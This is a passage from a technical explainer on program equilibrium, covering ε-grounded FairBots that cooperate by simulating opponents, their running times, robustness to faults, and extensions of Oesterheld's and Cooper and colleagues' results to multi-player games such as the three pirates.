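| 0.001 | 1,000 | 90% | 1.004 | 0.999 |

Lowering the probability from 0.3 to 0.05 reduces DefectBot's payoff by 1.00 and adds about 17 calls to the average chain. Lowering it from 0.05 to 0.001 reduces the payoff by another 0.20 and adds 980 calls.

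A player who is unsure of the exact payoffs also has reason to keep ε well below the limit. If R, P and S are 3, 1 and 0, then an ε of 0.3 supports an equilibrium only if T is at most 5.1, while an ε of 0.05 supports one for any T up to 5.85. Lowering ε further adds little to this range, because no positive ε works once T reaches 6.

The running time depends on both players' settings, since either program can end the chain. If player 1 uses ε₁ and player 2 uses ε₂, the chain that determines player 1's move has an average length of

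(2 − ε₁) / (1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)).

With ε₁ = 0.001 and ε₂ = 0.2, the chain averages only about 10 calls. Player 1 gives player 2 almost no opportunity to profit from defecting, and player 2's program usually ends the chain. But player 1 can't count on player 2 choosing such a large ε₂, because the players choose their programs at the same time.

Long chains are a bigger problem if the players have limited time. Filan once entered a tournament that disqualified any program that ran for too long. Some programs also set their own limits. BudgetBot, an example in *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, runs its opponent and copies the result, but defects if it has no answer after one second. Suppose that one second is enough for 100 calls. When BudgetBot plays the FairBot, only half of those calls have an ε clause, so the chain is still unfinished after 100 calls with probability (1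 − ε)^50. This is about 8% at ε = 0.05 and 61% at ε = 0.01. When that happens, BudgetBot defects against a program that would have cooperated with it.

A commenter on that post suggested giving each program an allowance of computing steps, called "gas", which it would share with the simulations it runs. This would firmly limit running time. But a program that could see its remaining gas might be able to tell whether it was in a simulation, and could then cooperate there and defect in the real game. The numbered copying programs could be exploited in the same way.

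Filan made a more general objection on AXRP, calling the method "a little bit wasteful" because two FairBots go back and forth for a long time to reach a result that was certain from the start. He compared them with programs that search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate. Two such programs need only as much time as the proof takes, and no ε makes their search longer.

Oesterheld largely agreed, especially for very small ε, but answered that the computer doesn't have to carry out every call. A compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, often finds shortcuts that don't change the program's results. If it recognised two programs of this type, it could draw the length of the chain at random from the right distribution. It would then start with the action of the program that ends the chain and apply the two programs' response rules in turn.

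Sampling the chain's length requires only one random number. If u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, then ln u / ln(1 − ε), rounded up, has exactly the same distribution as the length. With ε = 0.05 and u = 0.3, the length is 24 calls. Two FairBots cooperate whatever the length, so the compiler could skip this step for them.

Filan pointed out that such a compiler is in effect checking for certain proofs. Oesterheld agreed, but said it would only need to look for a few specific patterns, as ordinary compilers do, rather than search for proofs in general. He was also proposing a faster way to run the same FairBot. If an extra space or unusual code hides the pattern, the compiler can run the calls one by one, which takes longer, but the players still cooperate.

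The two-player FairBot has a finite average running time even without shortcuts, but this is harder to achieve for programs that run several simulations. Cooper and colleagues prove that the programs they designed for larger games halt with probability 1 but have an infinite average running time when ε is small. The number of simulations grows exponentially with the depth of the chain, so even rare deep chains make the average infinite. Most of the simulations are duplicates, so storing and reusing their results makes the average finite.

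### Other best responses and other equilibria

When ε is below the limit, every best response to the FairBot cooperates with it with probability 1. Many programs do this, including CooperateBot, which earns 3, the same as another FairBot would. An equilibrium is strict if a player who switches strategies always does worse, so two FairBots are not in a strict equilibrium.

Two CliqueBots form a strict equilibrium, because any change to either program's text leaves the player who made it worse off. This strictness makes them fragile. A program with an extra space is a different program, so if adding the space doesn't lower the player's payoff, the equilibrium can't be strict. The FairBot can tolerate differently written opponents only because its equilibrium isn't strict.

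The drawback is that player 1 could switch from the FairBot to CooperateBot without losing anything, and player 2 could then earn 5 by submitting DefectBot. If computing time reduced payoffs even slightly, player 1 would do better by switching, since CooperateBot saves an average of 19 simulations at ε = 0.05. Two FairBots would then no longer be in equilibrium.

The same weakness appears if many players meet in pairs and gradually adopt whatever programs do well. CooperateBots earn as much as the FairBots around them, so their numbers can grow by chance. If a share c of the population are CooperateBots and the rest are FairBots, a lone DefectBot earns 5c + 1.2(1 − c) on average. Once c passes about 47%, this is more than the 3 that everyone else earns.

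Tit for tat has the same problem with constant cooperators in the iterated game. Bendor and Swistak (1995), in *Types of evolutionary stability and the problem of cooperation*, describe conflicting claims about whether strategies like it are evolutionarily stable, which roughly means that a population using them can resist small groups of newcomers. Axelrod and William Hamilton concluded in 1981 that they are.

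Two DefectBots are also in equilibrium, because no program can earn more than 1 against DefectBot. A player who switches from DefectBot to the FairBot gets 0.95 instead of 1, so neither player has a reason to switch first.

Some pairs of programs that end in mutual defection are unstable. For example, two reversed FairBots defect with probability ε and otherwise copy each other. If one player switched to CooperateBot, its opponent would cooperate 95% of the time, and the player would earn 2.85 on average instead of 1. Two DefectBots are stable because neither would cooperate more if the other did.

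When ε is small, a player needs little confidence that the opponent will submit the FairBot to prefer it to DefectBot. Suppose ε = 0.05 and the opponent submits the FairBot with probability f and DefectBot otherwise. Submitting the FairBot earns 3f + 0.95(1 − f), and submitting DefectBot earns 1.2f + (1 − f), so the FairBot does better if f is above about 2.7%. At ε = 0.3, f would have to be above about 27%, because DefectBot does better against the FairBot and the FairBot does worse against DefectBot.

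## Converting other strategies from iterated games

The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates when it acts without simulating its opponent, and copies its opponent's action when it does simulate. Changing either rule gives a different program. Oesterheld's general method covers all of these programs, in any two-player game.

### The general recipe

Let π be a strategy for a repeated game. The recipe uses only two parts of it: the first move, which π makes before it has seen anything, and the response rule, which gives its answer to the opponent's last action. Either part may involve chance. Oesterheld calls the resulting program the ε-grounded π-bot:

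```
with probability ε:
    play π's first move
otherwise:
    run the opponent's program, with this program as its opponent
    play π's response to whatever action it returned
```

When π is tit for tat, this program is the FairBot. The two players don't need to have the same actions or payoffs, so the construction also works for a game between a buyer and a seller, for example. Each player's rule must then specify a response to every action the other player could take.

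When two π-bots play each other, they form the same kind of chain as two FairBots, but their response rules can change the action at each step instead of passing the first move up the chain unchanged.

In the prisoner's dilemma, three numbers describe everything the recipe can produce for a given ε. They are the probability m that the first move is cooperation, the probability c of cooperating in response to cooperation, and the probability g of cooperating in response to defection. If the opponent cooperates with probability q, the bot cooperates with probability

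p = εm + (1 − ε)[cq + g(1 − q)].

The FairBot has m = 1, c = 1 and g = 0. Setting all three to 0 gives a program that behaves like DefectBot. On AXRP, Oesterheld wondered how much variety there could be among programs that respond to only one action. He also told Filan that the iterated prisoner's dilemma has a large literature on good strategies, but he wasn't sure how much there is for other games.

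### Why the payoffs match

Suppose the opponent's program draws its action against the bot from a probability distribution s. The bot may simulate this program once, which returns an action b′. The program then runs once in the real game, where it plays b. Both actions come from s, and they are independent because each run uses fresh random numbers.

Write u(a, b) for the payoff to the bot's player when the bot plays a and the opponent plays b, a₀ for π's first move, and r(b′) for its response to b′. The bot's player then expects

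V = ε·E[u(a₀, b)] + (1 − ε)·E[u(r(b′), b)],

where E stands for the average over all the random draws.

Now suppose π plays the repeated game against an opponent who draws a new action from s in every round. In round 1, π plays a₀, so its expected payoff is E[u(a₀, b)]. In every later round, it responds to the opponent's previous draw b′ while the opponent draws a new action b, so its expected payoff is E[u(r(b′), b)]. If the game stops after each round with probability ε, then ε times the expected total payoff is again V, because the first round gets a weight of ε and the later rounds together get a weight of 1 − ε.

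Against an opponent that flips a fair coin each round, tit for tat cooperates in the first round and has an expected payoff of (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. In later rounds it copies the opponent's previous flip while the opponent flips again, so all four outcomes are equally likely and the expected payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25. With a weight of ε = 0.05 on the first round, the average is 2.21, which is also the FairBot's expected payoff against a program that flips a fair coin.

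The same argument gives the opponent's payoff if u is replaced with the opponent's payoff function. The opponent's program can arrive at s in any way, as long as it halts and behaves the same in the simulation as in the real game.

### Guarantees that carry over

Many useful facts about iterated-game strategies are guarantees against every possible opponent, including those who draw their actions from the same fixed distribution in every round. Every program in the program game matches one of these fixed-distribution opponents, so the guarantees also hold for the bot against every program.

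In his conversation with Filan, Oesterheld gave the example of exploitability, which is how much more an opponent can earn than the strategy's user. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, an opponent gains a lead of T − S over tit for tat by defecting while tit for tat cooperates. Before it can do this again, it must cooperate while tit for tat defects, which cancels the lead. The opponent's lead over the whole game therefore never exceeds T − S, or 5 points. Multiplying this by ε gives ε(T − S) = 0.25, which is DefectBot's lead over the FairBot.

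A similar calculation covers all the other strategies that fit the recipe. The opponent's average lead is (T − S)(p − q), and substituting the formula for p shows that it shrinks as q rises. DefectBot, with q = 0, therefore has the largest lead:

(T − S)[εm + (1 − ε)g].

The iterated game has the same maximum. Each of the opponent's moves changes the lead by a fixed amount in its own round and another fixed amount in the next, so the opponent maximizes the lead by defecting in every round. This agrees with Oesterheld's statement that a strategy and its program are exploitable to the same degree. Forgiving defections makes the strategy much more exploitable than cooperating on the first move does, because g has a weight of 0.95 and m only 0.05.

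If no opponent in the iterated game can do better against π than by always cooperating, then no program can do better against the bot than CooperateBot does. The reverse doesn't always hold, because the iterated game allows plans that no program can reproduce, such as defecting in every third round. In games with more than two actions, such a plan may do better against π than always cooperating, even though no program does better against the bot than CooperateBot.

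### Punishing, protecting and encouraging

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a defector lowers the opponent's payoff, which discourages defection, and is also the player's own best reply. Filan suggested that in other games a program's author would have to choose between these aims. The program would play its part in some good equilibrium with probability ε, and whenever the simulated opponent played its part too. Otherwise it could punish the opponent or play whatever was acceptable for its own player.

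In the game of chicken, the harshest response to an opponent can differ from the safest. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose each gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. The harshest response to a driver who goes straight is to go straight as well, but the safest is to swerve.

A bot that swerves on its first move and then copies its opponent is a punisher. Two of these bots are in equilibrium at ε = 0.05, and each player gets 3. But against a program that always goes straight, the bot crashes 95% of the time and its player earns 0.05. If the bot always swerved, its player would earn 1, but the opponent would earn 4 and have no reason to stop going straight.

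Filan thought that randomising between the two responses might combine their advantages, and in this game it partly does. If the bot answers "straight" with "straight" only 55% of the time, a program that always goes straight earns 1.91, well below the 3 it could get by swerving, and the bot's player earns 0.48 instead of 0.05. If the bot punished less than about 53% of the time, the opponent would gain by going straight occasionally.

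Oesterheld also raised the possibility of being slightly more cooperative than the opponent, in the hope of leading both players to a better outcome. This requires a game with degrees of cooperation. Suppose each player has three coins, each worth 1 to its owner if kept and 3 to the other player if given away. The bot's first move is to give nothing, and its response rule is to give one coin more than the opponent gave, up to three.

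When two of these bots play each other, they start from the worst possible first move, giving nothing, but the amount rises with each call. A chain of one call leads to no coins given, a chain of two calls to one coin, and a chain of at least four calls to all three. At ε = 0.05, about 86% of chains have at least four calls. Each player gives 2.71 coins on average and earns 8.42, close to the 9 from full cooperation. Two bots that only copied each other from the same first move would never give anything.

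The drawback is that the bot returns too much to programs that give less than the full amount. A program that always gives two coins receives three in return 95% of the time, so its player earns 1 + 0.95 × 9 = 9.55. Giving all three would earn only 8.55. Each player would gain by switching to the program that gives two, so the pair of bots is not in equilibrium. The rule that adds ε to the opponent's probability of cooperating, which the forum post *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* attributed to NicerBot, fails for the same reason.

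Oesterheld guessed that punishment alone is probably enough to determine which equilibria are possible. He still expected a robust strategy to take some steps towards cooperation, especially in games where players can cooperate in several ways that divide the gains differently.

### Forgiving mistakes

Tit for tat is known to handle mistakes badly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, and they then take turns defecting until another mistake interrupts them. Generous tit for tat reduces the damage by cooperating with probability g after a defection. The corresponding program is the FairBot with g above 0.

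Suppose that a fault makes every call, simulated or real, return the wrong action 1% of the time. Let d be the probability that a FairBot playing another FairBot ends up defecting. Before any fault of its own, it would defect with probability (1 − ε)d, because it copies a program that defects with probability d. The fault turns 1% of its cooperative moves into defections and 1% of its defections into cooperation, so

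d = 0.01 + 0.98(1 − ε)d.

With ε = 0.05, the solution is d = 0.01/0.069, or 14.5%. Each FairBot cooperates only 85.5% of the time, even though each call has only a 1% chance of going wrong. A chain has 20 calls on average, and the calls above a faulty one copy its defection up to the top unless a second fault reverses it.

For a generous bot, the last term is multiplied by 1 − g, because the bot ignores a share g of the defections it sees. With g = 0.25, this gives d = 0.01/0.30175, or 3.3%, so two generous bots each cooperate about 96.7% of the time. Their players earn 2.97 on average, compared with 2.83 for players with plain FairBots.

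Without faults, lowering ε costs only running time. With faults, it also costs cooperation, because longer chains contain more mistakes:

| ε | Cooperation between two plain FairBots | Cooperation between two bots with g = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.5% | 97.0% |
| 0.05 | 85.5% | 96.7% |
| 0.01 | 66.4% | 96.3% |
| 0.001 | 52.3% | 96.2% |

As ε approaches zero, the plain FairBots' probability of cooperating approaches one half. The generous bots' behavior hardly changes, because a defection rarely carries through more than a few calls, however long the chain is.

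These figures assume that the errors occur in the simulations. If the programs ran perfectly but 1% of the actions they returned for the real game were switched, two plain FairBots would still each cooperate 99% of the time. In the iterated game, an opponent sees a mistaken move and retaliates, but programs in the program game never observe the real moves, so a mistake made after they have finished can't trigger retaliation.

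Generosity also weakens the deterrent. Ignoring faults again, a generous bot defects with probability (1 − ε)(1 − g) times the opponent's probability of defecting, where the FairBot has 1 − ε alone. The condition that kept ε at or below 1/3 for the FairBot therefore becomes

(1 − ε)(1 − g) ≥ 2/3.

With ε = 0.05, g can be at most about 0.298, so 0.25 is just inside the limit. DefectBot also does better against the generous bot, which cooperates with it 28.75% of the time. It earns 2.15 instead of 1.20, and the generous bot's player earns 0.71 instead of 0.95.

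Once faults occur, neither a pair of FairBots nor a pair of generous bots is exactly in equilibrium. Mistakes can spread along each chain of simulations between two FairBots, and a player can avoid some of them by submitting CooperateBot, which runs no simulations. With 1% faults and ε = 0.05, a player who switches from FairBot to CooperateBot while the opponent keeps FairBot raises their payoff from 2.83 to 2.96. The same switch between generous bots adds only about 0.003. Generosity therefore almost removes the reason to abandon the program, but it increases the loss to any DefectBot.

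### Two chains of different lengths

The payoff formula treats the opponent as drawing from the same distribution in every round. If the opponent's program is also a π-bot, modeling the two programs as their two strategies playing each other can give the wrong answer.

When two bots in an iterated game both copy the opponent's last action, but player 1 starts by cooperating and player 2 starts by defecting, they swap actions every round. They therefore take turns exploiting each other and never cooperate in the same round.

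The programs do sometimes cooperate at the same time. Player 1's action comes from a chain that starts with player 1's program. If the chain has an odd number of calls, player 1's program also ends it, and the result is cooperation. If the number is even, player 2's program ends it and the result is defection. Player 2's action comes from a separate chain, where an odd number of calls gives defection and an even number gives cooperation. With ε = 0.05, a chain has odd length 51.3% of the time, and the two lengths are independent:

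| Length of player 1's chain | Length of player 2's chain | Player 1's action | Player 2's action | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | Odd | Cooperate | Defect | 26.3% |
| Odd | Even | Cooperate | Cooperate | 25.0% |
| Even | Odd | Defect | Defect | 25.0% |
| Even | Even | Defect | Cooperate | 23.7% |

In the iterated game, both players are always in the same round, so only the first and last rows can occur. Each program, however, in effect plays its own imagined game, and the two games usually stop at different rounds. As a result, player 1 earns 2.19 and player 2 earns 2.31, whereas the same strategies would earn 2.44 and 2.56 in the iterated game.

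The payoff formula still holds. Player 2's program cooperates with probability 48.7%, and tit for tat would earn 2.19 against a player who cooperated with that probability in every round. Tit for tat earns more against the actual strategy because that strategy's moves alternate with its own.

Cooper and colleagues prove a general version of this for the programs they later designed. Without shared random numbers, each program's action has the same distribution as its strategy's action in the last round of the repeated game, but the joint distribution of the players' actions may differ. They also show that this difference doesn't matter in games where each player's payoff is a sum of amounts that each depend on only one player's action, because expected payoffs then depend only on the distribution of each player's action.

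The version of the prisoner's dilemma that Oesterheld described on AXRP, in which each player keeps 1 or gives the other 3, is one of these games. Player 1 gets 3 if player 2 gives, and keeping adds 1 whatever player 2 does. With the two bots in the example, player 1's expected payoff is 3 × 0.487 + 0.487 = 1.95, the same as in the iterated game. The usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 don't split up this way, because the gain from defecting depends on what the opponent does.

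Two FairBots avoid the problem because their chains give the same result at every length. The mismatch is harmful when a good outcome depends on coordinated turns. If the reward for mutual cooperation is 2 instead of 3, taking turns in the iterated game gives the two players a combined average of 5 points a round, compared with 4 for mutual cooperation. When the same strategies are converted into programs, they earn 1.94 and 2.06, and the advantage of taking turns disappears. Programs that receive the same random numbers can keep their turns aligned by stopping their chains at the same depth.

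Forgiveness also helps when the bots have different first moves. If both bots in the example, with the usual payoffs, forgave a quarter of the defections they saw, they would both cooperate about 83% of the time instead of 25%.

### One remembered action

Some of the best-known strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma don't fit the recipe at all. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent first defects and then defects for the rest of the game. Win-stay, lose-shift, which Filan brought up on AXRP, repeats its own last action if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected. Both start by cooperating. Their next moves depend on both players' actions in the last round:

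| Own last action | Opponent's last action | Tit for tat | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Defect | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |

In the first two rows the opponent cooperated, and tit for tat responds the same way in both. The other two strategies respond differently in each row, so they also depend on their own last action. For grim trigger, the two last actions are enough, because it would not have cooperated in the last round if the opponent had defected before then. The simulation returns only the opponent's action, not what the bot did at the corresponding point in the imagined game.

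The program could try to find out by running a copy of itself too, but then each call would usually start two more. If h is the probability that such a program ever halts when every program it runs works the same way, then it must either stop at once or have both of its simulations halt:

h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

When ε is below 1/2, the probability of halting is the smaller solution, ε/(1 − ε). This follows from a calculation by Cooper and colleagues for programs that simulate two opponents. At ε = 0.05, the programs would halt about 5% of the time. Even when they did, the two simulations would have drawn separate random numbers, so their actions might not belong to the same round of the same imagined game.

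The recipe also excludes strategies that count rounds, such as one that cooperates unconditionally for the first ten. A call has no information about how many calls lie below it before running the opponent or stopping, and a simulation returns only an action, not the length of the chain. Oesterheld agreed with Filan that this limit is "very restrictive", and Cooper and colleagues later designed programs that can use a longer history.

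The missing strategies would be useful. For example, win-stay, lose-shift recovers quickly from mistakes. If one of two players using it defects by accident, both defect in the next round and both cooperate again in the round after.

Grim trigger deters defection more strongly than tit for tat because it never returns to cooperation after a defection. Alternating between defection and cooperation therefore does badly against it, and the only gain that matters is from a single defection followed by permanent punishment. With the usual payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation for any ε up to 1/2, compared with 1/3 for tit for tat. If the reward for mutual cooperation is 2, it can still do so for ε up to 1/4. No program from the recipe can make constant mutual cooperation an equilibrium in that game, since even the FairBot, which answers every defection it sees with defection, fails there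 at every ε.

Observing one action is also not enough to check whether an opponent is randomising as agreed. Cooper and colleagues show this with a trust game. Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. If player 1 sends it, the money doubles to $6, and player 2 either keeps $4 and returns $2 or keeps $2 and returns $4. The players might want player 1 always to send the money and player 2 to choose each division at random about half the time.

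This arrangement can't be an equilibrium if player 1 submits a program from the recipe. Player 1 always sends the money in this arrangement, so the program must send it even when it acts without simulating player 2's program. When it does simulate, the result is sometimes the greedy division and sometimes the generous one, and it must send the money in both cases. The program therefore never punishes greed, so player 2 would do better to be greedy every time and take $4 instead of an average of $3.

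## When the programs share no random numbers

Cooper and colleagues' programs can use a longer history because each one simulates every player, including its own, in each round of an imagined game. Simulating several players doesn't cause endless branching here, because one sequence of random numbers decides where all the simulations stop. In one version, all the programs receive the same sequence, so they all imagine the same game. In the other version, each program receives only a private sequence:

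```
read this program's own random numbers until one is below ε
let T be the number of random numbers before that one
for each round t from 1 to T:
    for each player j, including this one:
        run player j's program on the same sequence,
            with the first T + 1 − t numbers removed
        record its action as player j's move in round t
return π's action after these T rounds
```

In round t, the shortened sequence has t − 1 numbers left before the one below ε, so each simulated program looks back over the t − 1 earlier rounds. The programs in round 1 simulate nothing, and the real move corresponds to round T + 1. These programs halt with probability 1, and storing repeated results keeps their average running time finite. But player 1's program doesn't have player 2's random numbers, so it has to run player 2's program with its own. This gives it a fair sample of how player 2's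 program behaves, but not a prediction of what that program will do this time. Each player therefore has a separate imagined game, as with Oesterheld's original programs.

Oesterheld explained the problem to Filan using a third player called Alice. In the game that one of her opponents imagines, both opponents catch Alice defecting and punish her together. In the game that the other opponent imagines, everyone cooperates. In the real game, the first opponent therefore punishes Alice on its own while the second cooperates with her. Oesterheld said that without shared randomness, what happens in each program's imagined game is "complete fiction".

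Filan wondered whether a program might also mistake a punisher for the player who defected first. Oesterheld thought it wouldn't, because all the programs within one imagined game run on the same random numbers, so the record also contains the defection that the punisher was responding to.

### Three pirates and two lawyers

Cooper and colleagues show how much this matters with a game between three pirates who have plundered 30 gold pieces. Each pirate can cooperate, defect by trying to run off with more than a fair share, or hire a lawyer to enforce a fair split.

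| What the pirates do | Gold pieces |
|---|---|
| All three cooperate | 10 each |
| One hires a lawyer, two cooperate | 9 for the one who hired, 10 for the others |
| At least two hire lawyers | 9 each |
| At least one defects, at most one hires a lawyer | 14 each for the first two defectors in numerical order, 0 for everyone else |

A single lawyer is useless against a defector, because the pirate who hired him has no money left to pay him. Two lawyers can hold any pirate's payoff to 9, so the minimax payoff is at most 9. Full cooperation gives everyone 10, so by Tennenholtz's theorem it can be a program equilibrium.

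With shared random numbers, the programs can enforce full cooperation by cooperating if everyone has cooperated so far and hiring a lawyer otherwise. Suppose a pirate first defects in round k of the imagined game. If the real move corresponds to round k, nobody has seen the defection yet and the pirate gains 4. If it corresponds to a later round, both of the others have seen the defection and hire lawyers, and the pirate loses at least 1. A later round is (1 − ε)/ε times as likely as round k, so the pirate doesn't gain on average by defecting if this ratio is at least 4, which means ε ≤ 1/5. At ε = 0.05, the ratio is 19.

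When the random numbers are private, pirate 1 can submit a program that defects three quarters of the time. It reads its sequence up to the first number below ε, looks at the next number, and defects if that number is below 0.75. The other pirates' programs might then draw these numbers:

| Program | Numbers up to the first below 0.05 | Next number | Pirate 1's moves in this program's imagined game | Real action |
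|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate 1's | 0.44, 0.02 | 0.58 | Defects | Defect |
| Pirate 2's | 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.17, 0.03 | 0.40 | Defects in every round | Hire a lawyer |
| Pirate 3's | 0.71, 0.25, 0.01 | 0.91 | Cooperates in every round | Cooperate |

In pirate 2's imagined game, pirate 3 also notices the defections and hires a lawyer. The real pirate 3 cooperates, so pirate 1 gets 14 and the other two get nothing.

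Longer memory doesn't help pirate 2 or pirate 3 here. The simulations remove numbers only from the front of the sequence, and they never remove the number below ε or anything after it. All of a program's simulations of pirate 1 therefore use the same "next number" and return the same action, however many there are. If the deviator instead drew a fresh number in each round and defected 5% of the time, the record would contain at least one defection about 49% of the time at ε = 0.05. Using a single number for every round reduces this to 4.75%.

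To work out pirate 1's payoff, let q be the probability of defecting, and suppose that each of the other programs detects it with probability q. (The exact figure is (1 − ε)q, which is slightly better for pirate 1.) If they respond with lawyers, both lawyers appear with probability q², and pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise pirate 1 gets 14 for defecting and 10 for cooperating. At q = 3/4 this comes to

(9/16) × 9 + (7/16) × 13 = 10.75.

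They could respond by defecting instead. Because pirate 1 comes first in numerical order, this hurts pirate 1 only when pirate 1 is cooperating. The payoff is 14q + 10(1 − q)³, or 10 21/32 at q = 3/4.

| Pirate 1's chance of defecting | Payoff if the others respond with lawyers | Payoff if the others respond by defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.5 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| 0.75 | 10.75 | 10.66 |
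| 1 | 9.00 | 14.00 |

Lawyers deter constant defection but not occasional defection, while defecting in return deters only occasional defection. Between about 0.69 and 0.88, neither response brings pirate 1's payoff below 10. Cooper and colleagues also show that mixing the two responses is no harsher than using the harsher one alone, so these programs can't make full cooperation an equilibrium.

### Which outcomes survive

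The same reasoning gives a test for any game. Let sᵢ be the strategy that player i's program follows in equilibrium, which may be random, and let vᵢ be the player's expected payoff. Player i considers a program that behaves normally most of the time but, with probability q, switches to another strategy d. Write σⱼ(a) for player j's response to seeing action a out of turn, and σⱼ(d) for the average of those responses when a comes from d. The deviator then expects

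Wᵢ(q, d, σ) = uᵢ((1 − q)sᵢ + qd, (1 − q)sⱼ + qσⱼ(d) for every j ≠ i).

The first entry is player i's overall behaviour and the others are the opponents'. The function uᵢ treats them all as independent, because the programs cannot time the punishments or the deviation to coincide.

Cooper and colleagues prove that an equilibrium requires, for every player, some set of responses that makes every such deviation unprofitable. In symbols:

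vᵢ ≥ min over σ of max over q and d of Wᵢ(q, d, σ).

The minimum comes first because the opponents must fix their responses before they know q and d. The players must also be able to produce the payoffs by randomising independently.

An equilibrium certainly exists if deviating always costs something in proportion to its probability. For some positive number λ, the condition is

vᵢ ≥ min over σ of max over q and d of [Wᵢ(q, d, σ) + λq].

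The extra term leaves room for two imperfections. Opponents detect the deviation with probability (1 − ε)q instead of q, and the programs imitate random strategies with fixed sequences of actions, which is only approximately right at any given round. (The paper prints λq with a minus sign, but the proof needs a plus. With a minus sign, the sufficient condition would be weaker than the necessary one.)

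In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the harshest response to defection is defection, and W is 3 − q − q². Mutual cooperation passes with λ = 1. If the reward for mutual cooperation falls to 2, W becomes 2 + q − 2q², which reaches 2.125 at q = 1/4. Grim trigger can still sustain cooperation when that game is repeated, and programs with shared random numbers can sustain it too. With private random numbers, the FairBot fails to sustain it, and so does a program that remembers the whole imagined game.

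At q = 1/4, both players defect a quarter of the time and earn 2.125 each, the most that independent randomising can give them equally. Agreeing to play this way from the start meets the necessary condition but not the sufficient one, because a player who then switches to defection with probability q loses only 1.125q², which is less than any fixed multiple of q when q is small. For any positive ε, the slightly lower chance of detection therefore makes a small deviation profitable, so this arrangement fails too.

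Very small deviations give a quicker test, because two programs then almost never act on them at the same time. The test takes the gain from the deviation alone and subtracts the loss from each opponent's punishment alone. If the result is positive for every choice of punishments, no equilibrium of these programs has that outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation fails this test if 2R < S + T, and the FairBot also fails under this condition. The pirates pass the test because pirate 1 loses all 10 pieces if an opponent defects while pirate 1 cooperates, so pirate 1 profits only from a larger deviation.

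### Punishments that add up

The pirates' difficulty, that two lawyers have to appear together, disappears in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one from each player's action. For these games, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem with private randomness. The programs can sustain any payoffs that the players can produce by randomising independently, as long as every player gets strictly more than their minimax payoff.

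An example is a three-player game in which players 2 and 3 can each give 3 to everyone, including themselves, or take 8 for themselves, and player 1 can move 3 from one of them to the other. All three programs cooperate until someone defects. Player 1's program then punishes whoever defected first, and the other two programs defect.

If player 2 defects with probability q, the immediate gain is 5q. Player 1 and player 3 each detect this with probability at least (1 − ε)q, and each response costs player 2 another 3. The net gain is at most

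5q − 6(1 − ε)q,

which is zero or less if ε ≤ 1/6. At ε = 0.05, a player who always defected would get 5.3 instead of 6. It makes no difference that player 1 may catch the defection when player 3 misses it, because each punishment takes its 3 regardless of the other.

### Taking turns to be greedy

Longer memory can help two players even if their random numbers are private. In the earlier trust game, for example, programs that observe only one action can't support an arrangement in which player 1 always sends the $3 and player 2 returns $4 about half the time and $2 otherwise.

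The new programs can choose moves based on the round number. Player 2's program is generous in odd rounds of its imagined game and greedy in even rounds. Player 1's program keeps the money only if player 2 was greedy in the most recent round and that round was odd. Since each program's real move comes from a randomly chosen round, player 2's choice between generous and greedy looks like a coin toss to player 1.

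With ε = 0.05, player 2's program is generous 51.3% of the time, so player 1 expects $3.03 and player 2 expects $2.97. If player 2 were greedy in every round, player 1 would keep the money 48.7% of the time and player 2 would expect $2.05.

The timetable makes this equilibrium stricter than the FairBot's. If player 2 submits a program that tosses a fair coin in every round, it is generous almost exactly as often as the agreement requires but greedy in half of the odd rounds, so player 1 sometimes punishes it and player 2 expects about $2.27. Cooper and colleagues' programs treat opponents the same however their code is written, as long as it gives the same output for the same random numbers. If the agreed strategy involves no randomness, any program that plays it is acceptable.

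### Programs that learn only by simulating

A cleverer way of simulating might help the pirates. To find out, Cooper and colleagues define a large class of "simulationist" programs. A simulationist program uses the other players' programs only by running them. In each run it can supply any random numbers, but the programs it supplies as opponents must either come from the real game or be simulationist themselves. DefectBot is simulationist because it runs no other programs, and all the ε-grounded programs are simulationist too.

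The definition refers to itself to close a loophole. Suppose player 2 submits the FairBot, and player 1's program runs it against a test program that cooperates only if the fifth character of its opponent's source code is an "a". The FairBot usually runs the test program on the FairBot's own source code and copies the result. Player 1's program has then learned something about the FairBot's text without reading it directly. With three players, two programs could work together in the same way to check whether the third player's source code matches a stored copy. They would then treat a matching program differently from a non-matching one, even if both gave identical outputs on every input.

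Simulationist programs can do more than the ε-grounded ones. In a harsher trust game, player 1 has $3 to keep or send, and sending it again turns it into $6. Player 2 can keep all $6, or keep $2 and return $4. The aim is for player 1 to send and player 2 to be fair. If player 2 is greedy with probability q against an ε-grounded program that keeps the money whenever it detects greed, player 2 expects about

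(1 − q)(2 + 4q) = 2 + 2q − 4q².

This is more than 2 for any q below 1/2, so the fair outcome isn't an equilibrium.

It becomes one if player 2 submits a program that is simply fair, and player 1 submits a program that runs player 2's program twice, on independent random numbers, and sends the money only if it is fair both times. Greed with probability q now earns

(1 − q)²(2 + 4q) = 2 − 6q² + 4q³,

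which is less than 2 for every positive q. At q = 1/4, greed earns 1.69, where it would have earned 2.25 against a single test. Independent runs normally cause endless branching, but here player 2's program doesn't run anything. Oesterheld remarked to Filan that if only one player simulates, that player could take 10,000 samples.

Random choices limit simulation in other models too. Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues (2025) find in *Game Theory with Simulation* that when a simulator can't predict the other player's random draws, simulation no longer benefits both players in every game of trust.

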